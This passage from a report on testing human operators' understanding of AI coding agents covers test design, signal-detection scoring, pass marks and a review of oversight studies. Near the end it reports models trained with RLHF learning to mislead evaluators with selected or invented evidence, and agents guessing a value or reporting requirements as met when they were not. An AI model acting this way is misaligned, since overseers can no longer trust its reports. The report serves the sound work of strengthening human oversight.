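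Critics argue that stopping people disturbs the awareness that the experimenter wants to observe. Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* reports two studies in which the pauses were not intrusive. The dispute matters less for a coding agent, which can usually wait a few minutes, than for an aircraft in flight. A bigger problem is that blanking the screen turns the question into a memory test, whereas the agent's operator can normally scroll back through the trace. Testers could blank the screen only for questions about facts that operators need to have in mind when an approval request arrives, and leave the trace visible for other questions.

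A question can also act as a hint. An operator who has just answered a question about deleted orders will look more closely at the next deletion, so testers should not use the same trajectory to test whether that operator finds a fault.

**Predicting the next action.** A correct prediction suggests that the operator's expectations match the agent's behaviour, but it can be too vague to be useful. In the example, an operator could correctly predict "It will delete the old orders" without realising that the agent has the wrong idea of "old". Grigorev's agent had announced its last command, so he could have predicted it word for word. The test should therefore require the operator to predict both the action and what it will affect.

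A model is simulatable when a person can predict how it will behave on new inputs. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two tests of this property in 2017, which Hase and Bansal adapted. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict its output for an altered version of that input. The counterfactual test measures whether people know what causes the model's behavior without asking them to explain it.

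Hase and Bansal gave both tests to 32 students, using models that classified film reviews as positive or negative and people's incomes as high or low. They compared five methods of explaining the models and collected more than 2,100 responses. LIME, which lists the features with the most weight in a particular decision, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points. A method that showed a similar known example raised accuracy on altered inputs by almost 10 points. The other three methods did not clearly improve accuracy, though the margins of error were wide. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reviews further studies in which explanations failed to help, including one on a model that answers questions about images.

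In the counterfactual test, half of the alterations left the model's output unchanged. Without that balance, people can do well by always answering that the output will change. The test should also use alterations that could occur in practice. Hase and Bansal's program produced some altered reviews that didn't sound like anything a critic would write. A changed number in a settings file is more realistic, since the file could easily have contained that number.

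Asking operators to explain the agent's actions back covers all four levels and can reveal misconceptions that no multiple-choice option would have suggested. It also rewards people who write well, and an operator who merely paraphrases the agent's closing report may seem to understand. Testers can reduce this problem by listing the required facts beforehand, including some that the agent's report left out, and by not telling the markers who wrote which answer. If an operator leaves out a fact, the tester should ask about it before concluding that the operator didn't know it.

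**Finding planted faults** comes closest to the operator's actual job, so the pass mark should depend mainly on it. But it covers only the kinds of fault testers thought of, and operators who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual. An operator may also be right to reject an action but have the wrong reason. Siu and colleagues dealt with this by making participants choose why a specification was invalid, and the second half of the sample question does the same.

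The other four types help explain a miss. If an operator approved the deletion despite knowing that the agent had copied an extra year's worth of orders, they had read the trace correctly but overlooked what it meant. If they thought the agent had copied only orders more than two years old, they had not taken in what the trace showed.

### Recruiting the operators

If a company has too many operators to test them all, it should test a random sample rather than ask for volunteers, who are likely to do better than the rest.

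A comprehension test should separate results for experienced and inexperienced operators. In their second experiment, Paleja and colleagues had 30 people build a house in Minecraft with the robot. The 13 slower players finished sooner when they saw short status phrases. The 17 faster players took longer when they had explanations, probably because reading them took more time than it saved. An average over all 30 would have hidden both effects. Players overall still rated the robot as more intelligent with the decision tree than without explanations.

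Researchers often exclude participants who do not understand the instructions. Hase and Bansal dropped two students who scored low on a screening test, which made sense in a study of explanation methods. A company testing its operators cannot drop low scorers from its results, because they would still be approving deletions at work. It has to train them and test them again, or withdraw their right to approve.

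Some experiments replace human participants with language models, which are cheap and always available, and have them predict another model's outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined such experiments. The other model had got half of the cases wrong, so a stand-in that always gave the true answer would have scored 50 percent. On several datasets, stand-ins scored above 70 percent when given only a description of the task and the names of the categories, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the model they were predicting. Explanations added little to their scores.

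A language model standing in for a human operator might predict a coding agent's errors because it makes the same ones, an advantage the human would not have. Language models can help testers find badly worded questions, but their scores are not evidence of how well people understand the agent.

### Running the test with controls

People can score well without understanding what the agent did. The most useful safeguard is to give a second group the same task descriptions and questions but no trace. If asked which orders the agent has copied, this group will probably answer that it copied those more than two years old, because the request specifies them. They will be right if the agent followed the request. If this group answers a question nearly as well as the group with the trace, the question does not test comprehension and the testers should replace it.

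People can sometimes predict most of a model's outputs without an explanation. Before Hase and Bansal's students saw any explanations, they predicted 63 percent of the outputs correctly for film reviews and 71 percent for incomes. A score of 75 percent on the income data would look respectable on its own, but it is only 4 points above that baseline. The same students answered before and after seeing the explanations, so seeing the material twice may also have improved their scores. Randomly assigning people to separate groups, one with explanations and one without, avoids this problem.

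The test needs both sound and faulty trajectories so that it can identify operators who suspect everything as well as those with the bias towards approval that Siu and colleagues found. Testers should not reveal how many trajectories are faulty, since operators could then adjust their answers to match that number. The next section explains how to score both kinds of trajectory together.

A realistic proportion of faults is much harder to achieve. If an agent goes wrong in one run out of fifty, a test with ten faulty trajectories needs 500 in total, which would take each operator about 167 hours at twenty minutes per trajectory. Most formal tests will therefore contain far more faults than normal work does, and operators who see a fault in every second trajectory have good reason to stay alert. Siu and colleagues leave open how people's tendency to approve depends on how often they expect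 errors. Until someone measures this for agents, a company should treat the hit rate from such a test as an optimistic estimate.

An organization can supplement the test by planting an occasional fault in everyday work, as airport security does with fictional threats. One fault a week for each operator would give ten observations per operator in ten weeks. The faulty action has to run on a copy, or stop at a technical barrier, so that it does no damage if the operator misses it.

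The cases must also be new to the operators. In some earlier studies that Hase and Bansal reviewed, people predicted outputs for the same examples that the explanations covered, so the explanation could give the answer away. Colleagues who have already taken a company's test may also give answers away, so the company needs enough trajectories to replace any that people have discussed. The test material can also contain clues, such as a planted file with a more recent date than the files around it.

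Poché and colleagues show that such leaks can badly distort a result. They replaced category names with neutral labels to stop the stand-ins from relying on prior knowledge. They then added a sham explanation that only revealed which category each label stood for, and it beat every genuine explanation method. Designers of an operator test can check for similar leaks by giving a few people only the incidental details, such as file names and dates, and seeing whether they can pick out the faulty runs.

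Finally, the test should reproduce the operators' normal workload. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that situation awareness fell by about 20 percent as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. Testers can also question operators during a long exercise. In *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, a training exercise paused twice a day while military staff answered a questionnaire on their screens. However, the times were fixed in advance, and staff who know when the questions are coming can prepare for them.

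## Scoring the test and setting a pass mark

Suppose a company picks twenty of its operators at random and has each review ten trajectories, five with a planted fault and five without. No two operators get the same trajectory. Together they flag 71 of the 100 faulty trajectories and 18 of the 100 sound ones, so they judge 153 of the 200 correctly, or 76.5 percent. The company requires its operators to catch at least 80 percent of faults and must decide whether this result shows that they do.

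### Why percent correct misleads

Percent correct gives missed faults and false alarms equal weight. A second team might flag 95 of the faulty trajectories and 42 of the sound ones, while a third might flag 55 of the faulty ones and 2 of the sound ones. Both would also score 76.5 percent, but the second team would miss 5 faults and the third would miss 45.

The score also depends on what share of the test's trajectories are faulty. If only 1 percent were, an operator who approved everything would be right 99 percent of the time, while the twenty operators, who catch most faults, would be right about 82 percent of the time.

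Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, measures how well people can distinguish two kinds of case separately from how readily they raise the alarm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for studying how well people detect AI systems' errors. The analysis starts from the operators' hit rate, H = 71/100 = 0.71, and their false-alarm rate, F = 18/100 = 0.18.

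The theory assumes that each trajectory arouses some degree of suspicion, and that an operator flags it when the suspicion passes a personal threshold. Faulty trajectories arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound ones look worse than some faulty ones. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

d' = z(H) − z(F) = 0.55 − (−0.92) = 1.47

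Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Operators with a d' of 0 cannot tell faulty trajectories from sound ones. An operator with a d' of 1.47 who saw one faulty and one sound trajectory side by side would pick out the faulty one about 85 percent of the time, according to a formula in Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*.

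Response bias, c, describes where the threshold lies:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ (0.55 − 0.92) = 0.18

A c of zero means that operators lean neither toward flagging nor against it. These operators' positive value means that they are slightly reluctant to flag. The second team, which flags almost everything faulty and much that is sound, has a c of −0.72.

Low sensitivity and a high threshold need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. Usually their threshold has risen, and lowering it would not restore the sensitivity of inspectors who had become worse at seeing faults. The company could tell its operators to be more suspicious, but if their sensitivity (d') stayed at 1.47, raising the hit rate to 80 percent would push the false-alarm rate to about 27 percent. To catch more faults without more false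 alarms, the company has to improve the trace or the training.

Response bias can also shift without any change in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received an AI recommendation that was right 70 percent of the time, while others had no AI help or explored the evidence without a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present, with c between 0.19 and 0.34 lower than in the group without help. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold. Word puzzles are very different from server commands, but a line in the trace describing the next step as safe could plausibly shift operators' thresholds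 too. A company that compared two displays by percent correct would not notice the shift.

A high d' is not enough either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, mentions a hit rate of 99 percent with a false-alarm rate of 58 percent. That pair gives a d' of 2.12, well above the twenty operators' 1.47, but an overseer who rejects more than half of all sound work is of little use. The paper also counts "right-reason hits", where the overseer names the real fault. If only 60 of the company's 71 hits named the planted fault, its hit rate for understanding would be 60 percent.

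The formula for d' assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for faulty and sound trajectories, which cannot be checked from yes-or-no answers. Pooling answers from people with very different thresholds also distorts d'. The formula fails for perfect scores too, because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of trajectories, separately for faulty and sound ones. An operator who flags all five faulty trajectories and none of five sound ones then has H = 5.5/6 and F = 0.5/6, which gives a d' of 2.77. Because of these problems, the pass mark should be based on H and F, with d' used for diagnosis.

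### Calibration of confidence

Testers can ask operators for more than a yes or no, such as the probability that each trajectory is faulty. If operators are well calibrated, about 30 percent of the trajectories they rate as 30 percent likely to be faulty will be faulty.

The Brier score summarises such answers. For each trajectory, the tester subtracts the outcome (1 for faulty, 0 for sound) from the stated probability and squares the difference, then averages the squares across trajectories. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

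Suppose the twenty operators put the probability of a fault at 90 percent for every trajectory they flag and 10 percent for every one they approve. Each of their 153 correct judgments adds 0.01 and each of their 47 errors adds 0.81, so their Brier score is (1.53 + 38.07)/200, or 0.198. That is better than always saying 50 percent, but they are overconfident in both directions, since 80 percent of the 89 trajectories they flagged were faulty, as were 29 (26 percent) of the 111 they approved. If they had stated 80 and 26 percent instead, the same flags would have scored 0.179.

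Most of the gap between 0.179 and a perfect score arises because the operators sometimes fail to tell faulty trajectories from sound ones, and adjusting their confidence can't fix that. The Brier score combines this problem with miscalibrated confidence, so the company should also list how often the operators were right at each level of stated confidence. Confident approvals of faulty trajectories are the errors that matter most.

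### How much 200 answers can show

A hit rate of 71 percent in one test is only an estimate of how these operators would do on many more faults. Each operator gives five of the 100 answers on faulty trajectories, and an operator who misses one fault is more likely than average to miss the next. The company therefore can't calculate the margin of error as if the answers were 100 independent trials.

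A standard correction divides the number of cases by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of faulty trajectories for each operator and ρ is the correlation between answers by the same operator. With five faulty trajectories and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, so 100 cases carry about as much information as 71 independent ones. The 0.1 is an assumption, and a company should estimate the correlation from its own results because it can be much higher. For example, 71 hits could come from twenty operators who each caught three or four faults, or from fourteen who caught all five and six who caught one between them, and the correlation is much higher in the second case.

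Testers can then calculate a 95 percent confidence interval. Wilson's method is a good choice because, unlike the simplest formula, it works with small samples and with rates close to 0 or 1. For a rate p and n independent cases, its limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With p = 0.71 and n = 71.4, the interval runs from about 60 to 80 percent. The company has therefore not shown that its operators catch at least 80 percent of faults, since that rate is at the very top of the interval. Without the correction, the interval would be 61 to 79 percent, which overstates the precision of the estimate.

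The correction treats the twenty operators as a sample from a larger staff. If they were the whole staff and the company made no claim about anyone else, differences between them would not add this uncertainty.

Answers about the same trajectory also resemble each other, because some faults are harder to see than others. If the company had given all twenty operators the same ten trajectories to save work, a correlation of 0.1 between answers about one trajectory would by itself have reduced the 100 cases to the equivalent of about 34 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that accounting for clusters of related answers tripled the standard error on one reading test for language models, which had several questions per passage, but raised it by only 10 percent on another. Testers therefore cannot assume the same correction for every test.

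### When faults are rare

Half of the trajectories in the test were faulty. Suppose that in actual use the agent completes 10,000 trajectories a year and 1 percent are faulty. If the operators perform as they did in the test, they will flag 71 of the 100 faulty trajectories and 1,782 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only about 4 percent of their 1,853 flags will be correct.

The operators are no worse than before. A flag from them still multiplies the odds of a fault by H/F, which is about four, but those odds now start at only 1 to 99. An approval is still informative, since about 1 in 280 approved trajectories is faulty, compared with 1 in 100 of all trajectories. But calibration doesn't carry over from the test to work, where an operator who learned to say 80 percent when flagging a trajectory would be far too confident.

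Investigating the flags at twenty minutes each would take about 618 hours a year, or nearly nine hours for every fault caught. That is worthwhile if the fault would have deleted the customer database, but far too long if it would only have misfiled a report. False alarms also delay sound work and take attention away from real problems. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes the same problem in search and rescue, where a team that mistakes a harmless object for an explosive is slower to deal with the real one.

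Operators who find that 25 of every 26 flags lead nowhere will probably flag less. Research on visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray image, shows a similar change when targets become rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report them (g = −1.80, in standard deviations), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professional searchers did not reliably differ from novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may overstate the shift.

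Lapses of attention may contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked mind wandering in 60 people who searched for rare or common targets, and concluded, in the words of their title, that *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

These figures may not carry over to people who read an agent's trace, but they indicate which way a test containing many faults is likely to err. If the twenty operators kept their d' of 1.47 but became so reluctant to flag that they caught only half of the faults, their false-alarm rate would fall to 7 percent. Almost 7 percent of their flags would be right, instead of 4 percent. A manager who looked only at wasted reviews would see an improvement, but 50 faults a year would get through instead of 29.

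Feedback can make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. This is a reason for caution about planting faults in everyday work if the company also confirms each correct approval. Wolfe and colleagues had more success with short bursts of frequent targets and feedback, separated by long stretches without feedback. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of their seven remedies that raised detection, and it also raised false alarms.

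### Setting the mark from the harm

A round number such as 80 percent needs a justification. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat human oversight as one layer in a larger system of risk management and judge it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A company can work backwards from the harm it is willing to accept. The expected number of faults that do lasting damage in a year is:

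trajectories × share faulty × (1 − H) × (1 − s)

where s is the share of missed faults that another safeguard stops or reverses. In the example, the agent produces 100 faulty trajectories a year. Suppose that the shop can undo deletions for thirty days, which rescues 80 percent of the faults that operators miss, and that it can bear four lasting losses a year. Then 100 × (1 − H) × 0.2 must be at most 4, so H must be at least 80 percent. At the measured rate of 71 percent the company should expect 5.8 losses a year, and at the lower end of the interval about 8. Without the undo function the same tolerance would demand a hit rate of 96 percent.

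The calculation depends on an accurate value for s, which the company has to measure on the faults that operators actually miss. An automated check that relies on the same misleading settings file as the agent will often miss the same faults as the operator. If two operators reviewed every trajectory and missed faults independently, at least one would flag 92 percent of the faulty ones, but also 33 percent of the sound ones. In practice their misses will overlap, and Wolfe and colleagues found that letting two people search together did not help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* nevertheless found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over screening by two people, so a company should not expect planted faults to replace a second reader.

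The time available for review sets the limit on false alarms. If the company can spend 200 hours a year on false alarms, at twenty minutes each, it can review 600 of them, or 6 percent of the sound trajectories. Catching 80 percent of faults within that limit requires a d' of about 2.4. The twenty operators are far below that, and changing their threshold would not raise them to it.

For some harms, even one loss in ten years would be too many. In the example, meeting that limit would require a hit rate of 99.5 percent with the undo function in place. To demonstrate that rate, a team would have to catch 765 independent faults without a miss. Adding a technical barrier is then more worthwhile than lengthening the test. Rare harms need their own statistical bounds in any case.

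### Judging the lower bound

US drug regulation has a pass rule that suits comprehension tests well. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) covers studies that test whether ordinary people understand the label of a medicine sold without a prescription. Before the study, the manufacturer sets a target comprehension rate for each important message, based on the medical consequences of misunderstanding it. The study succeeds only if the lower limit of the 95 percent confidence interval is above the target. When a label has several such messages, the study should typically succeed on every one.

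The twenty operators fail by this rule, because their lower limit is 60 percent and the target is 80 percent. To pass, they would have had to flag at least 90 of the 100 faulty trajectories. For false alarms, the upper limit has to be below the pass mark. The operators' upper limit is 28 percent, assuming the same correlation.

Judging teams by their average score instead would reward luck. A team that really catches 75 percent of faults would average 80 percent or more in nearly one test in five of this size, and more often in smaller tests. Under the lower-bound rule, a smaller test is harder to pass, so a company that wants to rely on its operators has to gather enough evidence that they catch faults.

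The number of operators needed depends on how far their true hit rate exceeds the pass mark. The table gives approximate numbers for an 80 percent chance of passing, which is the lowest the FDA suggests. They are based on five faulty trajectories per operator and a correlation of 0.1.

| Mark for the hit rate | True hit rate | Independent faulty cases needed | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
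| 80% | 85% | 471 | 132 |
| 80% | 90% | 108 | 31 |
| 80% | 95% | 42 | 12 |
| 90% | 95% | 239 | 67 |

Adding operators helps more than giving the same operators more trajectories. If each of the twenty operators reviewed ten faulty trajectories instead of five, the 200 cases would be equivalent to about 105 independent cases. Forty operators reviewing five each would provide the equivalent of 143. Twenty operators could never provide the equivalent of more than 200 independent cases, however many trajectories they reviewed.

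No individual can meet this rule in a test of reasonable length. The interval starts at 57 percent for an operator who catches five faults out of five, and at 60 percent for one who catches nine out of ten. A personal mark of nine in ten, like the one for the coding agent above, works only as a screen, because an operator whose true catch rate is 70 percent would pass about 15 percent of the time, and one whose true rate is 90 percent would fail about a quarter of the time. The claim that oversight works therefore has to rest on the group's results, while the personal mark keeps the weakest operators from approving anything until they have had more training.

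### What a pass licenses

Suppose the company improves its trace and tests twenty more operators on new trajectories, and they flag 92 of the 100 faulty ones. The lower limit is now 83 percent, so they meet the pass mark for hits. The company may then claim something like this: "Operators who have completed our training, reviewing version 4 of the agent with the current display and three minutes for each decision, catch at least 80 percent of faults of the kinds we planted."

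That claim covers only the staff from whom the company drew its sample, and only the version of the agent they reviewed. The FDA likewise lists a new target population and a substantive change to the label among the reasons it might require a study.

The kinds of fault matter as much, because an overall hit rate can hide a weakness on one kind. In the first test, the 71 hits might have been 47 of the 50 faults in which the agent touched the wrong data and 24 of the 50 in which it changed access rights. If both kinds could do serious harm, the company needs a pass mark for each and enough cases of each to test it. The test gives no hit rate for kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

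The FDA also warns that label comprehension studies do not predict how people will actually use a medicine, and it relies on separate studies for that. A company can similarly plant faults in operators' ordinary work, at a rate closer to the real one, and record how many they catch. If operators caught 92 percent of faults in the test but catch only 60 percent during ordinary work, the company should base its decisions on the lower figure.

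## What tests of people overseeing current AI have found

Researchers have only recently begun to test how well people follow the work of AI agents, and nobody has published a test as demanding as the one outlined above for the coding agent. Laboratory studies of agent displays have had between eight and fourteen participants each. Some studies check people's answers against a ground truth, while others only ask people how well they think they understood. The studies also differ in what people saw: a full trace, the model's reasoning text, a written explanation or a short request for permission.

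### Reading an agent's trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with twelve people who worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. The last study tested the interface mentioned earlier, which made people more confident but not much more accurate. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and shows the user its plan, a description of each action, regular screenshots and summaries of groups of steps.

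In the first study, each participant gave the agent three tasks at once. It had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, and work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and refuse irreversible actions. Excluding runs that ended in technical errors or ran out of time, participant and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations wrong.

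These counts combine the agent's mistakes with people's failure to correct them, so they do not measure how often people caught mistakes. The aquarium task gives a better idea of what people noticed. In six runs the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed. The system had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said that this rather defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

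Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter ways of presenting a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A cited summary linked each claim to a screenshot. A specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and marked which requirements the agent had met. Participants could always open the full trace. When the agent's answer was wrong, they judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the cited summary and 65 percent with the specification. Each design had its own three tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap.

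Half of the participants in this study explained at least one wrong verdict by saying that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. Judging work by its process has some merit, because people can assess a plan quickly from their own experience, and an agent that skips an obvious step deserves suspicion. One participant caught an error this way, after seeing that the agent had never checked one of the task's criteria.

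But a sensible plan is poor evidence that the agent carried it out correctly. To work out how much the aquarium passes would save, anyone would look up both sets of prices, multiply the cost of the daily tickets by four and subtract the cost of the passes. An agent could follow this plan whether it read the child's price off the page or guessed it. The plan looks the same either way, so approving of it does not help an operator detect the guess. The flowchart showed little except the plan, which may be why people did worst with it.

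The mere presence of evidence also reassured participants. Some accepted a wrong answer because they could see a screenshot for every criterion they had thought of, although they had not opened all the screenshots. In the final study, most participants checked the parts of a run that had a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

In that final study, twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four in a copy of the standard trace display and four in a new interface that added the specification and linked each requirement to the relevant part of the trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. The published averages imply the following counts.

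| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per run | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The hit rate was 54 percent with each display, so accuracy improved only because there were two fewer false alarms. Even before correcting for repeated answers from the same people, the 95 percent interval around that hit rate is wide, from about 35 to 72 percent.

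Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that people took 230 seconds instead of 271 on the wrong answers they caught (g = −0.65). Across all runs, the gain in speed was smaller (−0.29). The intervals for both effects include zero. The interval for the rise in confidence after people missed a wrong answer barely excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88).

The new interface might raise operators' confidence because its annotations followed the agent's own account. The researchers prepared them by hand and put a green check mark beside a requirement even when the agent had wrongly reported it as complete, so operators who trusted the check mark were relying on the agent's claim. A company that generated such a checklist automatically would face the same problem unless something other than the agent decided what to tick.

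The 54 percent may overstate how many errors people would catch at work. Participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not do this in everyday life.

### Finding facts and feeling informed

Two other groups built displays for agents that run for an hour or more, and both report that people did better with the displays. The groups measured different things, so their results support different claims.

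In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) compared how well eight people answered questions about an agent's work using the AgentGUI interface and the agent's standard dashboard. The agent had done two tasks: training an image classifier and repeatedly revising a prompt for answering medical questions. Each participant answered 14 or 15 questions about a run of one task in AgentGUI, and as many about a run of the other in the dashboard. The questions covered, for example, how the agent had spent its time, which files it had produced and which commands it had run. Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and answered 93 percent correctly with AgentGUI and 80 percent with the dashboard.

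The gain in speed is better supported than the gain in accuracy. One participant scored 50 percent with the standard dashboard, while the other seven averaged about 84 percent, so that person accounts for much of the difference in accuracy. During the quiz, participants also received directions to the relevant information. This made the comparison fairer to people new to both displays, but an operator trying to find an unexpected fault would not have those directions.

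In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their own understanding. Fourteen researchers each submitted two questions from their own field, and an agent worked on each for an average of 84 minutes. A run produced about 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. Participants then had twenty minutes to review each run, one in Atlas and one in a standard workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer. Atlas shows the run as a tree that includes the directions the agent postponed or rejected, with its recorded reasons.

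Participants rated how well they could see what the agent had decided and why. The median rating was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the standard workspace, and all fourteen participants preferred Atlas for this. The standard workspace held the same list of rejected directions, but participants had to find it in a long transcript. For harder judgments, such as whether two findings contradicted each other, some participants found the two workspaces equally useful.

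Nobody checked whether the participants' beliefs about the runs were correct. A researcher who reads in Atlas why the agent dropped a hypothesis may feel well informed even if the stated reason was not the real one. The nurses who worked with a patrolling robot, described earlier, became more confident about features they had never learned about, and the same could happen to people using Atlas. The ratings are good evidence that researchers prefer Atlas and that it makes rejected options easier to find, but not that it would help people catch more of an agent's mistakes.

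AgentGUI's results support a stronger claim, that people can more quickly look up what an agent did without losing accuracy. Knowing what an agent did is the first level of understanding. The study did not measure whether people could tell a sound run from a faulty one, so it provides no hit rate either.

Thirteen of the fourteen participants in Suh and colleagues' study said that they normally review an agent's work by skimming and concentrating on what looks important, and only two read a run's outputs from beginning to end. In earlier interviews with twelve researchers and engineers, one described finding by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another had seen a single wrong condition in the code invalidate a whole experiment, and caught it only because the result looked suspicious to an expert. Someone who skims could easily miss both errors.

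### Following the model's reasoning

Many agents also display reasoning text, which operators often read to find out why the agent acted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 115 software practitioners in which 67 percent said they check an agent's reasoning, logs or trajectory. About 42 percent said they sometimes cut this short or skip it because of time, fatigue or too much information.

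Reading a model's reasoning text carefully may not help people much in working out why it acted as it did. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which steps in a model's reasoning had influenced a later step. They determined the correct answers with counterfactual measurements, which work on the same principle as rerunning an agent with one input changed. Participants chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing.

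Levy and colleagues also scored the majority's answer on the questions where participants largely agreed. The majority was right on only 42 percent of them. Careless mistakes by people who had roughly the right idea are unlikely to explain this, because pooling the answers should have removed most of those errors. So participants often agreed on a wrong account of how the model had reached its conclusion, presumably because they read its text as they would read a person's argument.

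Despite this result, reasoning text can still be useful to an operator. If an agent writes that it is about to delete a database, the operator can stop it without knowing which earlier sentence led to that plan. Participants also did not have to say whether the model's conclusion was correct, which may be easier. But the result is evidence against using reasoning text to answer the second of the four questions, why the system acted, or to mark operators' answers to it.

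### Persuasive errors and fluent explanations

In the experiments so far, nobody had made the errors harder to see, but training can do that unintentionally. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly, and people can rate a wrong answer highly if it convinces them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer, either to a question about a long text or to a programming problem. After the training, they accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the questions about texts and 18 points for the programs. Some of the trained models' wrong answers relied on selected or invented evidence,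 and some of their faulty programs were harder to read.

Those experiments used single answers from models that developers have since replaced, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents. But a related problem has appeared in language models' explanations of agents' work. Few operators have time to read a whole trace, so a company may ask a model to summarise it. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) had people evaluate such summaries against the traces. The agents had answered questions using tools such as web search and a calculator.

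Evaluators assessed 26 summaries that a model wrote directly from the trace. They agreed 73 percent of the time that the text contained the essential information, but judged 46 percent of the summaries unfaithful to the trace and only 31 percent satisfactory overall. An operator who has only the summary could not tell that it is wrong, even though it reads well and seems complete.

Vineis and colleagues propose a more laborious method:

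1. A language model breaks the user's goal down into separate requirements.
2. For each step of the run, it proposes whether the agent was treating each requirement as settled and whether the trace contains evidence for it. Each proposal has to point to a place in the trace.
3. A conventional program discards proposals with invalid references and compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence. It keeps information that came from outside, such as a search result, separate from what the agent wrote itself.
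4. A language model turns the resulting record into prose and may not add anything to it.

This method would show an estimated ticket price as a requirement that the agent treated as settled without outside evidence. Evaluators rated 97 percent of the resulting explanations satisfactory overall.

The quality of an explanation depends more on the structured record behind it than on the final writing. When Vineis and colleagues had a model fill in the whole record in one attempt, it recovered only 6 percent of what human annotators had recorded, compared with 82 percent for the full method. People judged 90 percent of the explanations based on these records to be faithful to them, but only 48 percent contained the essential information about the run. Checking an explanation against its record is therefore not enough, because the record may misrepresent the run.

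Another language model could not reliably do the checking either. On 23 of the direct summaries, people rated 22 percent positively overall, while a language model rated 83 percent positively. A company that used such a model to approve its summaries would have approved most of those that people did not rate positively.

The human evaluation covered only 32 traces from 12 questions, and the direct summaries came from a relatively small model; a stronger model might write better ones. More importantly, the evaluators rated the explanations without measuring whether reading one improves someone's understanding of the agent. The method also cannot recover anything missing from the trace, and it does not check whether the agent's final answer was right. Testing comprehension would require giving operators these explanations and then asking them about the runs.

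### Answering permission requests

Permission requests differ from the material in the other studies because operators have to act on them while the agent waits. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests. Salerno and colleagues cite an older figure of 93 percent.

The 97 percent approval rate covers only the requests people still see. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. Operators in those sessions exercise the least oversight, but they do not affect the approval rate because they have no requests to approve or refuse.

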